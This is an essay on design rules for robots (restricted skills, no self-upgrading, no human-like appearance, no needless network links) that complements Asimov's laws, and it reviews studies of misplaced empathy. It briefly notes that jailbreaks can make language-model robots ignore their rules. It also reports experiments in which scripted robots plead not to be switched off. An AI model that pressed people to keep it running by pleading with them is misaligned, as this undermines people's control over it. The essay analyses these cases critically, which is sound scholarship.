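# Design rules for robots as a complement to Asimov's Three Laws: limits on capability, appearance and connectivity

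## Rules for building robots and rules for robot behaviour

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules of behaviour for the robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov devised the laws with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940 and first published them in the 1942 story "Runaround". They have influenced real robotics as well as fiction. According to *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his long fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager.

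Other rules are for the people who make robots, and determine what a robot is and what it can do before anyone switches it on. Four such rules would complement Asimov's: robots should have few skills, be unable to upgrade themselves, not look human, and not be connected to a network without need. These rules aim to prevent misplaced empathy, meaning concern, trust or attachment out of proportion to what a robot can feel, understand or do. They also aim to make misuse harder, whether by a robot's owner, its manufacturer or someone who hacks it.

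### Why engineers do not build in the Three Laws

Asimov was writing against a stock plot in which robots turn on their creators, and he wanted robots that were plainly the work of engineers. His stories still needed conflict, and he later recalled with relief that the 61 words of the laws had always left room for another conflict. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch a vital fuel from a pool and senses danger to itself there. Obedience and self-protection balance, so the robot runs in circles around the pool until a human deliberately walks into the same danger and the First Law outweighs everything else.

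Clarke read Asimov's stories as thought experiments in system design. Much of the trouble in them comes from how robots interpret words. One robot is told to pull a bar "firmly", uses a robot's strength, and ruins the control mechanism of an experiment. Another can read minds and treats hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. Even the meaning of "human" can be tampered with, because a robot's designer decides what it will recognise as one.

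Real robots would have the same difficulty. In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) ask how a robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, or obey every order when people get confused about what instructions mean. The First Law is also too absolute for ordinary life. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because it would injure the patient. The Second Law lets anyone give orders, which few owners would want.

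Language models have removed one well-known objection to Asimov's laws, which is that rules written in English can't be programmed into a robot. In 2009 the roboticist Daniel Wilson asked how anyone was supposed to program laws written in English, and Rodney Brooks of the robot manufacturer iRobot said, "I can't build Asimov's laws in them." Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* quotes both. Engineers can now write rules in plain English at the start of a model's instructions and have the model check each proposed action against them. *AutoRT* (2024), which describes a system for directing many robots at once, does this with an edited version of Asimov's laws. It omits the clause about harm through inaction, because its robots could do so little. It also ranks self-protection above obedience, because people's requests were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots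 were to endanger people.

A model that can read a rule can still fail to apply it reliably. Sermanet and colleagues had models judge whether an instruction was undesirable in a given scene (leaving a kitchen unattended with the stove on, for example) and compared the answers with people's. The best set of rules, which a model had generated from everyday scenes, produced 84.3% agreement and did better than rules written by hand, but model and people still differed on roughly one judgement in six. These models dated from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The team also stress that written rules are not enough without a secure system whose camera images and other inputs can be trusted.

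Boden and colleagues consider the remaining objection, which concerns responsibility, the most important. Better models would not resolve it. Asimov's laws address robots as if they were people, but laws should apply to the humans who design and use robots. A robot cannot pay damages or lose a licence. If the robot has the duty to prevent harm, a manufacturer whose product hurts someone can use that as an excuse.

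### Design, conduct, disclosure and liability

A care robot might work in the flat of an older man who lives alone, bringing him his tablets, picking things up from the floor, and sending readings of his pulse and movements to a clinic. At least four kinds of rules could apply to it.

A conduct rule is an instruction to the robot about how to act, such as never to give a man more than his prescribed dose of tablets. To follow it, the robot has to identify the tablets, keep track of time, and work out whether the man has already taken some. A design rule is for the maker and concerns what the robot is and can do. It could require a dispenser that holds one day's tablets and that only a pharmacist can refill. If the software then gets everything wrong, the most the man can receive is a day's supply at once.

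A disclosure rule specifies what people must be told. It might require the manufacturer to tell the man that the robot records him and that a clinic receives the recordings. This informs him without changing the robot. A liability rule determines who is responsible for harm after it happens. If the wrong tablet makes him ill, the rule establishes whether the manufacturer, the clinic or the daughter who bought the robot has to pay.

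Software blurs the line between conduct rules and design rules, because somebody has to build the conduct rules in. A practical test is whether the limit still holds when the robot misjudges its situation. *AutoRT* instructs the robot not to touch sharp objects such as knives, but that protection disappears if the robot mistakes a knife for a spoon. The ban is therefore a conduct rule, even though engineers wrote it. According to the same instructions, the robot has only one arm and so cannot do jobs that need two. This is a design limit, because it holds even when the robot makes a mistake.

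Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) argue in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* that robots need not be taught the laws, since good engineering can produce the same result as a by-product. Their example is the modern car, with its lane assistance and automatic braking. Both features protect people, although nobody demanded that manufacturers install the First Law. The example is a little too convenient, because an automatic brake helps only if it detects obstacles correctly. Still, it shows that a narrow function that engineers can test may replace a general command to prevent harm.

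Design rules are less flexible than conduct rules. The one-day dispenser is a nuisance when the man wants to visit his sister for the weekend. A conduct rule could make an exception for the trip, but the dispenser applies the same limit whatever the reason. The two kinds of rule therefore work best together. The maker removes abilities that the job does not need, and conduct rules govern the use of the rest.

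### The EPSRC principles

The most influential attempt to write rules for people rather than robots is British. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities held a retreat on robotics with guests from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. Edwards (2010), a technology lawyer who took part, posted a preliminary version of the rules online on 1 October under the heading "Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists". The group's agreed text of five principles went online in 2011, and a journal published it in 2017 as the paper by Boden and colleagues.

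The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, one of the drafters, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the funders feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics had all seen how eagerly people invest their own identity in machines, and they worried that this could let companies and governments manipulate people.

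Under the first principle, robots are multi-use tools, and nobody should design one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. The drafters compared robots to knives and farmers' guns, which most societies control without banning, and conceded that an inventive owner could probably use any robot for violence. Bryson reads the principle as a correction of the First Law because a robot is not a responsible party, so the duty not to kill has to become a duty on people not to build tools for killing. According to Bryson, most of those present had pacifist sympathies but accepted the exception because armies already used robots, and a code that opened with an obvious falsehood would have persuaded nobody.

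The next principle is that humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and that they should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy. The drafters' example, which is close to the care robot above, is a machine that collects information about a vulnerable person day and night and transmits it to a hospital. Its designers have to balance the medical benefit against the patient's privacy and right to refuse treatment. They should ensure that nobody keeps the data longer than necessary, and consider provisions such as an off-switch. This principle replaces the Second Law. Bryson objects that even the idea of a robot obeying implies that it is a moral agent.

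The third principle treats robots as products, which manufacturers should design using processes that assure safety and security. The drafters had in mind the standards and tests that already cover toys and household appliances, plus protection against hacking. Under Asimov's Third Law, a robot must protect itself, but robots, in Bryson's words, "have no selves", so the principle protects people from unsound robots. An earlier draft would have let manufacturers and owners build in a capacity for self-defence. The group removed this because it decided that no robot should carry arms to protect itself, including devices that give thieves an electric shock.

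The other two principles have no counterpart in Asimov. One is that robots are manufactured artefacts, that designers should not make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that their machine nature should be transparent. The drafters welcomed robot toys as company for people who cannot keep a pet. They feared that a manufacturer might wait until the owner had grown fond of the toy, then claim it has needs and charge for meeting them. As an example of excess, Bryson describes an owner who hires a house sitter so that the robot won't get lonely. The group found this principle the hardest to put into words and left open how to achieve it. They considered visible bar codes, or a public database where a parent could look up what a robot does.

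Under the last principle, people must be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Britain has a register of car keepers but not of cat or dog owners, and the drafters thought robots should be treated more like cars. With a register, an injured person would know whom to approach first, even if the designer and user turned out to share the blame.

The weapons and product principles are design rules. The compliance principle covers both design and use, the transparency principle combines a design rule with a disclosure rule, and the principle on legal responsibility supports rules of liability. None of the five is a conduct rule, and none limits the number of a robot's skills, its freedom to change its own software or its access to networks. The drafters knew that robots might learn and that outsiders might hack them, but they asked designers to think ahead and secure the product,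 which is a weaker demand than leaving out the features that create these risks. The principles have still spread widely. BS 8611, a 2016 British Standard on the ethical design of robots, incorporates them, and the trade association Silicon Valley Robotics adopted an adapted version in the same year.

### Other codes, for builders and for robots

Ten years before the retreat, *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)* (Bryson, 2000) suggested a professional body for people who create artificial people. It would be modelled on magicians' associations, which hold their members to a code and teach the public how deceptive a good magician can be. One reviewer took the idea for a joke, but the motive was serious. In 1993 and 1994 Bryson had worked on Cog, a robot project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Strangers, many of them doctoral students at Harvard and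 MIT, kept saying unprompted that it would be unethical to unplug Cog. At the time, the robot was a heap of aluminium and motors that did not work and was not plugged in. Bryson argued that products which exploit such feelings do real damage, because people have limited time and devotion, and what they give to these products is lost to people and animals who need it.

Members of the league would have made three promises to consumers. "Honesty" meant never persuading anyone that an agent's needs matter as much as those of humans or animals, and stating on the product that its joys and sufferings are a programmer's devices. "Serenity" meant saving the state of any agent that learns, so that a power cut does not erase a character the user has become attached to. "Selflessness" meant never creating an agent that suffers or has good reason to fear its own death. The first is a disclosure rule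 and the others are design rules. Serenity differs from the other two promises because it assumes that users will become attached and tries to soften the effects. A rule against human-like design goes further than anything in Bryson's code, which would have regulated the makers of humanoid agents without asking them to stop.

Greg London's "Robotic Bill of Rights" took the opposite course and added to the robot's own duties. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2006) reproduced its seven amendments to Asimov's laws in *A Robotic Bill of Rights*. A robot must act in its owner's best interests, must not hide any order from the owner, and must refuse anything that conflicts with the owner's standing orders. The owner alone can override all standing orders and halt any order in progress. If someone else gives the robot a command, it must tell the owner who gave the command and what the command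 would do, then wait for permission.

The amendments fill a gap, since Asimov's Second Law lets any passer-by give orders. But they are all conduct rules, and to follow them the robot has to recognise its owner, judge that owner's interests, and predict what a stranger's order would lead to. One reader replied to Schneier that this last task would require clairvoyance. The amendments also give the owner more power, which does little to protect anyone the owner wants to harm. The amendment on halting would be far more dependable as a design rule requiring a switch that cuts the robot's power.

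Robin Murphy and David Woods published a third approach in 2009, which Andra Keay, the managing director of Silicon Valley Robotics, recommends in Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023). Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the humans working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards. The second requires a robot to respond to people as their roles warrant, so it might ignore a hacker completely. The third allows a robot enough independence to protect itself, provided that it can smoothly return control to a human. Murphy and Woods acknowledge the irony that robots able to respond well and hand over control smoothly have to be more capable than the ones engineers were then building. This requirement conflicts with any rule that limits a robot to a few skills, because a care robot that can tell a nurse from a burglar, for example,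 needs abilities that a tablet dispenser does not.

### The four design rules

Each of the four design rules needs a slightly more exact statement. A restricted skill set is a fixed, short list of tasks that a robot can perform, with no means of performing others. The rule against self-upgrading forbids a robot to change its own software, skills or hardware unless a responsible person approves the change. The rule against human-like design concerns the features a maker chooses, such as a face, and not the habit people have of seeing human traits in almost anything. A needless connection is a network link that the robot's task does not require; the care robot's link to the clinic is therefore allowed. Applied to that robot, the rules and their bearing on the two aims look like this:

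| Design rule | In the care robot | Bearing on misplaced empathy | Bearing on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted skill set | It dispenses tablets, picks up light objects and sends readings | Some: it has no small talk for the man to mistake for friendship | Strong: fewer abilities for anyone to turn to harm |
| No self-upgrading | New software runs only after a named person at the clinic approves it | Slight: a robot that seems to develop alongside its owner invites attachment | Strong: the robot in the flat stays the one that somebody tested |
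| No human-like design | It is a cabinet on wheels, without a face | Strong: this is the rule's main purpose | Some: the maker has less affection to exploit |
| No needless connection | It has a link to the clinic and no other | Little | Strong: fewer ways in for attackers and fewer ways out for private data |

The two aims are connected, although the columns separate them. Bryson notes that a family may come to regard a robot as a pet or a trusted relative and forget for a while that it can transmit whatever it sees and hears. Attachment makes the robot's network link more dangerous because people say things in front of it that they would not tell its manufacturer.

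No published code appears to contain all four rules, which come from different authors with different machines and dangers in mind. The closest to a joint statement is *What is good robot design?* (2016), a short text by Silicon Valley Robotics on Robohub. It borrows the motto "less" from the industrial designer Dieter Rams, calls for no extra features or unnecessary interactions, and adds that "humanoids are not always the best robots". It does not mention self-upgrading or networks. The remarks about "less" appear only in the preamble, and are not repeated in the five laws that follow, which the association adapted from the EPSRC principles. Other lists aimed at builders cover different ground. Frank Pasquale's four laws, in Brooklyn Law School's *The New Laws*, begin with a rule that robots should complement professionals and not replace them. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* calls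 a robot's appearance a promise about what it can do.

### Misuse by owner, outsider and maker

An owner can misuse a robot by turning it on other people. The daughter who bought the care robot might use its camera to watch her father's visitors, or have it withhold things from him until he signs a document. Conduct rules built around the owner's wishes don't protect him. Restricting the robot's abilities gives him some protection, because a robot that measures movement with a simple sensor has no pictures to show her. However, owners have physical access to the robot and can alter it. Barthelmess and Furbach would like an international ban on robots that violate the First Law, modelled on the treaty against chemical weapons, but they admit it would be hard to police because arming a harmless drone is easy.

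Outsiders can get into a robot through its network connection or by talking to it. Language models are open to "jailbreaks", wordings that get a model to ignore its rules, and Sermanet and colleagues report that researchers have already demonstrated such attacks on commercial robots. The EPSRC group worried about intruders in 2010 in the context of open-source software, and asked what would happen once "script kiddies", novice hackers who rely on other people's tools, had access to robots. Leaving out a network connection closes that route altogether, whereas security software has to keep working for as long as the robot does. Limits on a robot's skills restrict what an intruder can do after getting in.

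Rules for makers work worst against misuse by the maker, because a company that intends to exploit its customers will not follow a voluntary design rule against doing so. The care robot's manufacturer could give it a pleading voice and sell a subscription that makes it sound cheerful, or pass the man's daily routine to an advertiser. Readers of Schneier saw the problem in 2006. One pointed to cars that report regularly to the manufacturer and that the police can have switched off remotely, and asked whether machines like these are loyal to the buyer or to the company. Somebody other than the maker therefore has to check compliance, which is easier for some rules than for others. Any visitor to the flat can see whether the robot has a face, but it takes an expert to find out where it sends its data.

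## Misplaced empathy: what it is and how strongly robots evoke it

A pleading voice benefits the care robot's manufacturer only if the man feels something when he hears it. Whether that feeling, or any trust he places in the robot, is misplaced empathy depends on the particular machine. He can reasonably trust it to count out tablets if it counts them correctly, but not to notice that he looks unwell if it has no sensor that could detect this.

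The word "empathy" is slightly imprecise here. *Is it possible for people to develop a sense of empathy* (2024) defines empathy as the ability to understand and experience another person's feelings, and notes that researchers still disagree about whether the word fits responses to robots. A robot without feelings has none to share, so people react to it as they normally would to another creature's feelings. This assumes that today's robots feel nothing; whether a later robot could deserve concern is a separate question.

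### Anthropomorphism, human-like design, attachment and deception

People easily confuse misplaced empathy with four things that often accompany it, including anthropomorphism and anthropomimesis. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) separates these two by who is responsible. Users are responsible for anthropomorphism, which is perceiving human qualities in a robot, and developers for anthropomimesis, which is human-like design. A review cited in the paper found seven definitions of anthropomorphism across 57 studies. Axelsson and Shevlin expect human-like design to encourage anthropomorphism in most cases. But people also see human qualities in machines that have no human features, and a machine with too many human features can seem fake.

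Anthropomorphism, human-like design, attachment and deception can each occur without misplaced empathy. A driver who says that the satnav "thinks" the car is in a field is anthropomorphising, but feels nothing for the device. A crash-test dummy has a human-like design, yet engineers crash it without regret. A retired engineer who keeps a broken factory robot as a souvenir of a first job is attached to it, but the attachment doesn't rest on any mistake about the robot. A manufacturer that hides a microphone in a robot vacuum cleaner deceives the owner, who may have no feelings for the machine.

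People can also trust a robot too much without feeling misplaced empathy for it. Suppose the man with the care robot stops checking his tablets because the machine has never been wrong. The robot is a plain cabinet, he isn't fond of it or inclined to think of it as a person, and the manual tells him to check every dose. His trust still exceeds what the machine can do, and a rule against human-like design would not help him.

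The distinctions matter for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. Axelsson and Shevlin would hold designers responsible when a user's mistaken impression follows directly from aggressively human-like features, and would place more of the responsibility on users whose impressions are idiosyncratic. They make an exception for children and people with cognitive impairments, because designers can foresee that these users will attribute qualities to a machine that it doesn't have.

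### Knowing that a robot is a machine

Adults who feel sorry for a robot usually know what it is. Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, calls this "the gap problem", a term from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. We know through reason that a robot is a machine, but we experience it as something more.

Some of the clearest evidence of misplaced empathy comes from people's own words. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 online volunteers one of three clips, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot; in the others, people kicked and shoved a two-legged robot or a humanoid. "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings," one viewer wrote. Another judged the treatment morally acceptable but added, "I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." Not everyone reacted this way. One person reported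 thinking "Nothing, its a robot" after watching the spider-like robot lose its legs.

Movement alone seems to be enough to make people see intentions in an object. Brookings' *How humans respond to robots* (2014), by the roboticist Heather Knight, gives the example of a falling leaf. We see it as an object while it drifts, but if it suddenly starts to keep close to a passing butterfly, we say that it has "seen" the butterfly and is "following" it. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, describe a 2019 experiment in which the robot was a small ball rolling on a dome. Participants only had to sort its movements by direction, towards the front or the back, but they still read them as willingness or unwillingness to interact, even when this reading conflicted with the sorting task.

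Talking machines can also evoke misplaced empathy through their language. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that coherent, emotional or responsive sentences create the impression of a mind behind them, much as people see faces in clouds. Knowing that one is dealing with a computer may not prevent this. If so, a rule that only requires telling people a robot is a machine may have little effect, because they will often know that already.

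Expertise doesn't prevent misplaced empathy either. Bryson, who has argued for decades that people owe robots nothing, saw a video in which a Boston Dynamics engineer kept poking a humanoid robot with a stick while it tried to lift boxes. Bryson told Molinsky, who presents the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, that the engineering was intellectually impressive and that the video provoked the same gut response in Bryson as in everybody else.

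A feeling of this kind can be harmless, as when people cry over characters in films. Its effects on what people believe about a robot and how they act matter more, and the main experiments differ in which of these they measured.

### Watching a robot being mistreated

The best-known study of people's feelings towards robots, *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2012), used Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot made by Ugobe. Each participant watched one video of someone treating Pleo kindly and another of someone torturing it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, there were forty volunteers, and the robot purred and babbled when shown affection and cried and made choking noises when abused. The torture video increased the participants' physiological arousal. Afterwards they reported more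 negative and fewer positive feelings, and expressed concern for the robot. Participants who had spent ten minutes with a Pleo beforehand reacted no differently from those who had never seen one.

Menne and Schwab (2018), in *Faces of Emotion*, showed each of 62 people either the friendly treatment or the torture of the same robot. The self-reports matched the earlier results. Because people may report the feelings they think they ought to have, Menne and Schwab also coded participants' facial muscle movements. Lowered brows, which are common in anger and sadness, appeared more often during the torture. Raised lip corners, the main movement in a smile, appeared in both groups.

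The caution about self-reports was justified. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used software to analyse webcam recordings of volunteers, almost certainly the same 201 described above. Those who watched the humanoid reported about as much anger as those who watched the two-legged robot, but their faces showed hardly more anger than those of people who watched the spider. Either the software missed much of the anger or some of the reported anger was mild.

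The Pleo team followed up their experiment by scanning the brains of people who watched someone mistreat or cuddle a person, a robot or a box. Yang and colleagues summarise research of this kind as showing that seeing a robot abused activates the brain in patterns like those for a human victim, but significantly less strongly. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) found no significant difference between how moral people considered the abuse of a robot and the abuse of a human when they rated 16 video clips of violence and abuse.

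Equal disapproval is weaker evidence of misplaced empathy than it may seem, because people can condemn an act without believing that it hurts the victim. Many of Yang's volunteers criticised the character of the person who did the kicking. "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" one asked. Someone who reasons this way may still have an accurate view of the robot.

### Switching off a robot that objects

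The central experiment on people's conduct toward robots is a German study by Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. They recruited 89 people, nearly all students, and lost four to technical faults. The remaining 85 each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter chose Nao's replies from a script. For some participants Nao joked and talked about itself ("One time I ate a pizza as big as me"), and for the rest it kept to the tasks.

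The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao asked 43 of them not to switch it off and said it was scared it would not brighten up again. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 participants with whom the robot stayed silent.

Those who did switch off a protesting robot hesitated for ten seconds on average, compared with just under five when it said nothing. People took longest, about 14 seconds, when the Nao had been businesslike before it objected, and about six seconds when it had been friendly. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to make sense of a sudden display of fear from a machine that had shown no emotion. Friendliness had no significant effect on whether people left the robot on. A robot that claims to be afraid may therefore influence people more than one that is only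 friendly, and a rule for makers could forbid such claims without banning conversation.

Horstmann and colleagues asked all fourteen people who had left the robot on for their reasons, including the one whose robot had been silent. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Some reasons were simpler. Three people said they had been given a choice, two hoped the robot would keep interacting, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. Most participants found the decision easy. They also knew they were in an experiment, and many were on technical courses and may have been curious about what the robot would do next.

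Later studies had similar results. According to Oberlender and Erel, a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues found that people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to comply when a robot asked to stay switched on. Oberlender and Erel tested a robot that made no plea and had no human shape. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes in front of an industrial robot arm, which greeted them with a nod and leaned over as if interested in their work. They then pressed its off switch. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as is normal, and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of these 20 students described what they saw with words such as "dying" or "lifeless". For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up first, and only three of the 20 described this negatively.

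People also say that a phone or a car battery has died, so the vocabulary alone proves little. But some of the students called the collapse sad, unsettling or even "tragic". Oberlender and Erel conclude that designers should plan how a robot shuts down. A gentle shutdown spares people's feelings, but it also strengthens the illusion that the robot warrants empathy. The students who saw the arm fold itself up rated it as more likeable, more intelligent and more alive.

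### Robovie in the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, asked 90 children, 30 each aged nine, twelve and fifteen, what they believed about a robot. Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid on wheels, which showed them an aquarium, chatted, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94 per cent gave. A second experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie replied that this was unfair and hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway, and a 50-minute interview with the child followed.

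Fifty-four per cent of the children said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and zero for a broom. The researchers also applied a stricter test of moral reasoning. A child had to think the act wrong, think it would still be wrong in a country where everybody did it, and give a reason based on fairness or harm. By that standard, 31% objected to putting Robovie in the closet, compared with 74% for a person.

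Sixty per cent of the children said that Robovie had feelings, 77% that it could be their friend and 57% that they could trust it with a secret. Yet only 14% thought that nobody should own it, and 11% that nobody should sell it. When asked whether it was alive, 38% would not say yes or no, and one child called it "half living, half not". Thirty-seven per cent of the fifteen-year-olds objected to the closet, compared with 70% of the twelve-year-olds.

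As with Nao, a hidden person controlled Robovie, because no robot of the time could have behaved so well by itself. Four in five children rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was in charge. They were partly right to believe they had an intelligent partner, but the experimenters had deceived them into thinking it was the robot rather than the hidden operator. This limits what the study can show about the robots of 2012, but it matters less today because language models can hold such a conversation without a hidden operator.

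### Soldiers, visitors and a diet coach

There is less evidence from the field. The most quoted case is that of PackBot, a bomb-disposal robot made by iRobot, which soldiers send towards explosives instead of going themselves. Knight reports that the company has received boxes of shrapnel, the remains of robots after an explosion, with a note that read, "Can you fix it?" When offered a new robot, the soldiers replied, "No, we want that one." Knight explains that after a long time with a robot, a soldier may feel that it has saved his life again and again.

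This is a manufacturer's anecdote, without dates or numbers, and there are other possible explanations. For example, the soldiers may have preferred a machine whose quirks they knew. Even if they were grieving, their attachment would have mattered most if it had made them hold the robot back before the explosion and send a person instead. Nothing in the story suggests that it did.

Bryson's visitors at MIT went further and made a moral claim, saying it would be unethical to unplug the robot Cog, which was then a torso with no arms and a head with cameras in place of eyes. When Bryson answered that it was not plugged in, they replied that if you did plug it in, it would be unethical to unplug it. This too is an anecdote, with no count of the visitors who walked past without comment, but nobody had set up the situation to produce the reaction. *Just an Artifact*, a paper by Bryson and Kime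 that grew out of the episode, traces exaggerated hopes and fears about AI to a culture that has not yet accepted that language and reasoning are no longer uniquely human. That explanation fits talking machines better than it fits Cog, which did nothing at all.

Cory Kidd tested a robot weight-loss coach in a better-controlled study in 2008, which Knight describes. He asked people to record their diet and exercise for six weeks on paper, on a touchscreen, or on a touchscreen attached to a small robot that made eye contact and spoke. Everyone who used paper gave up early. Almost everyone with a robot finished and accepted an offer of two more weeks, but few of those with only a touchscreen did. Most of the robot users named their robot, and one stopped answering the researcher's calls to avoid returning it. The attachment lasted for weeks and affected users' behaviour, mostly to their benefit.

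### Three harms

Freire and colleagues count 21 concerns in the literature about anthropomorphism, mainly about language models. For robots, three harms matter most to the case for design rules, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The first concern is that people spend money and care on machines at the expense of humans and animals. Bryson makes this argument, and Navon cites several philosophers who share the worry, including Steve Torrance, who extends it to the sacrifice of human lives. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024) refers to an experiment in which people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans if they attributed feelings to it, though no lives were actually at stake. None of the experiments above measured whether people who spent time or money on robots spent less on humans or animals. The argument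 also assumes that affection comes in a fixed amount, but an hour with a robot may replace an hour of television just as easily as an hour with a grandchild.

If people see a robot as somebody, they may also hold it responsible for harm and excuse its maker or owner. Navon mentions that people might also come to see themselves as machines and shirk responsibility for their own acts. Both claims rest on argument rather than experiment. The experiments on mistreatment cannot settle the matter because the robot in them is always the victim, and viewers readily blamed the humans. A proper test would have a robot injure someone through a design fault, vary how human the robot seemed, and ask participants who should pay.

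The best-supported claim is that empathy for robots gives manufacturers leverage over customers. In Horstmann's experiment, a robot's short, scripted plea changed people's decisions. According to heise's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?*, Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University found that people feel guiltier about treating a robot badly if it simulates pain, and whining sounds, sad eyes and trembling arms are enough to do this. These experiments show that designers can produce guilt and compliance on purpose, but not that companies have made money this way or how much customers would pay before they became annoyed.

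### Do brief reactions in a laboratory matter?

A pang of sympathy in a laboratory may be weak evidence of what people go on to believe or do. Oberlender and Erel acknowledge that they questioned participants straight after the shutdown, before anyone had time to calm down, and did not test the effect of repeated shutdowns. There is also evidence that people act against their sympathy under slight pressure. Horstmann and colleagues describe a repeat of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. All the participants showed compassion or unease, but all gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's comparable experiment with a human victim. In another study, everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed while doing it.

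The closet experiment had a similar result. More than half of the 90 children later said in an interview that the experimenter had treated Robovie wrongly, but the researchers recorded a spoken response from at most four of them while it was happening. Although children seldom contradict adults in a laboratory, this is a large gap.

Other results count against the objection. Knight describes a group that did team-building exercises with six dinosaur robots and then refused to destroy them with a hammer. They gave in only when the experimenters threatened to destroy all six unless the group broke at least one. Reluctance to wreck an expensive toy may explain some of this, a problem Kahn and colleagues raise about earlier research on robot dogs. But it can't explain why the thirteen people left Nao on, since switching it off would have cost nobody any money. And people in the obedience experiments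 were yielding to an experimenter who stood over them, while a man alone with a care robot has nobody telling him to ignore it.

The objection matters more for some harms than for others. An attachment has to last for months or years to divert care from people. Short experiments cannot show whether it does, so the evidence comes from owners of companion robots. Beliefs about a robot may also fade or stop short of moral claims. When researchers analysed more than 3,000 postings in online forums about AIBO, a robot dog, about 60% credited it with mental states, but only 12% with any moral standing. Leverage requires much less, because a customer can decide whether to renew a subscription in about the time that Horstmann's participants spent hesitating over the button.

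## Making robots look like machines

A company has more leverage over a customer when its robot seems like a person. A rule against human-like design aims to weaken that impression. Its supporters disagree about how much it should forbid, and the evidence supports some versions better than others.

### Four versions of the rule

The mildest version of this rule is that a robot must not pass for a person. A care robot with silicone skin and glass eyes could comply by introducing itself as a robot. A stricter version requires that people can recognise a robot on sight, which rules out the silicone skin but still allows a white plastic humanoid with a visor for a face. An even stricter version bans humanoid bodies unless they are needed, which rules out the plastic humanoid if a cabinet on wheels can deliver pills just as well.

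The remaining version forbids displays of emotion, such as a smile, a whimper or a claim to have been lonely. This rule is independent of the ones about bodies. A maker could follow it and still build a humanoid, or follow every rule about bodies and still give a faceless cabinet a pleading voice.

The mildest version of this idea appeared in science fiction in 1974, when the Bulgarian writer Lyuben Dilov added a Fourth Law to Asimov's in his novel *Icarus's Way*: "A robot must establish its identity as a robot in all cases." The law governs conduct, but Dilov's reason for it concerns design. Designers in the novel had been spending heavily on making robots look as human as possible, which led to misunderstandings. That spending is wasted if a robot has to say what it is. Nikola Kesarovski, another Bulgarian author, added a Fifth Law, that a robot must know it is a robot. In his story, a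 humanoid hugs someone to death because it has not established that it is a robot. Dilov's law would not have helped, because a robot can only announce its identity if its software has identified it correctly.

Dariusz Jemielniak proposed another Fourth Law in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2024. It would forbid a robot or AI to deceive people by impersonating a human. The law would cover chatbots and telephone voices as well as machines with bodies, and it would allow a robot to have any kind of body, provided the robot did not deceive anyone.

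The EPSRC principle that a robot's machine nature should be transparent is closer to the demand that people can recognise a robot on sight than to a ban on displays of emotion. It is much narrower than such a ban because it rules out only deception that exploits vulnerable users. Silicon Valley Robotics kept that limit in its adapted version on Robohub, which refers to "the illusion of emotions and agency", and added that robots should not misrepresent their capabilities.

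In *The New Laws of Robotics*, Pasquale tells builders that robots and AI should not "counterfeit humanity". The argument covers humanoid bodies in general, as well as machines that could pass for a person. Pasquale sees little to gain and plenty to lose from putting software into a humanoid body in hospitals, schools, police stations and factories. Because the objection depends on this balance, it leaves room for an exception where a job needs a human form.

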